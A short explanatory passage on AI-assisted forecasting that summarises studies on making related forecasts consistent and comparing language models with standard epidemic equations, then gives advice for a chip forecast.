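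In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This removed 82 to 90 per cent of the inconsistency between them and improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent. Adjusting the numbers until they added up, without reading the reasoning, improved the score by only 2.8 per cent.

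For a chip forecast, it is therefore better to ask an AI system for all the branches at once, with its reasons, than to ask about each one separately. The calculations should still be done with explicit formulas. When Lee and colleagues asked the 24 models about an epidemic without vaccination, a standard set of equations beat 17 of them using only the same information.
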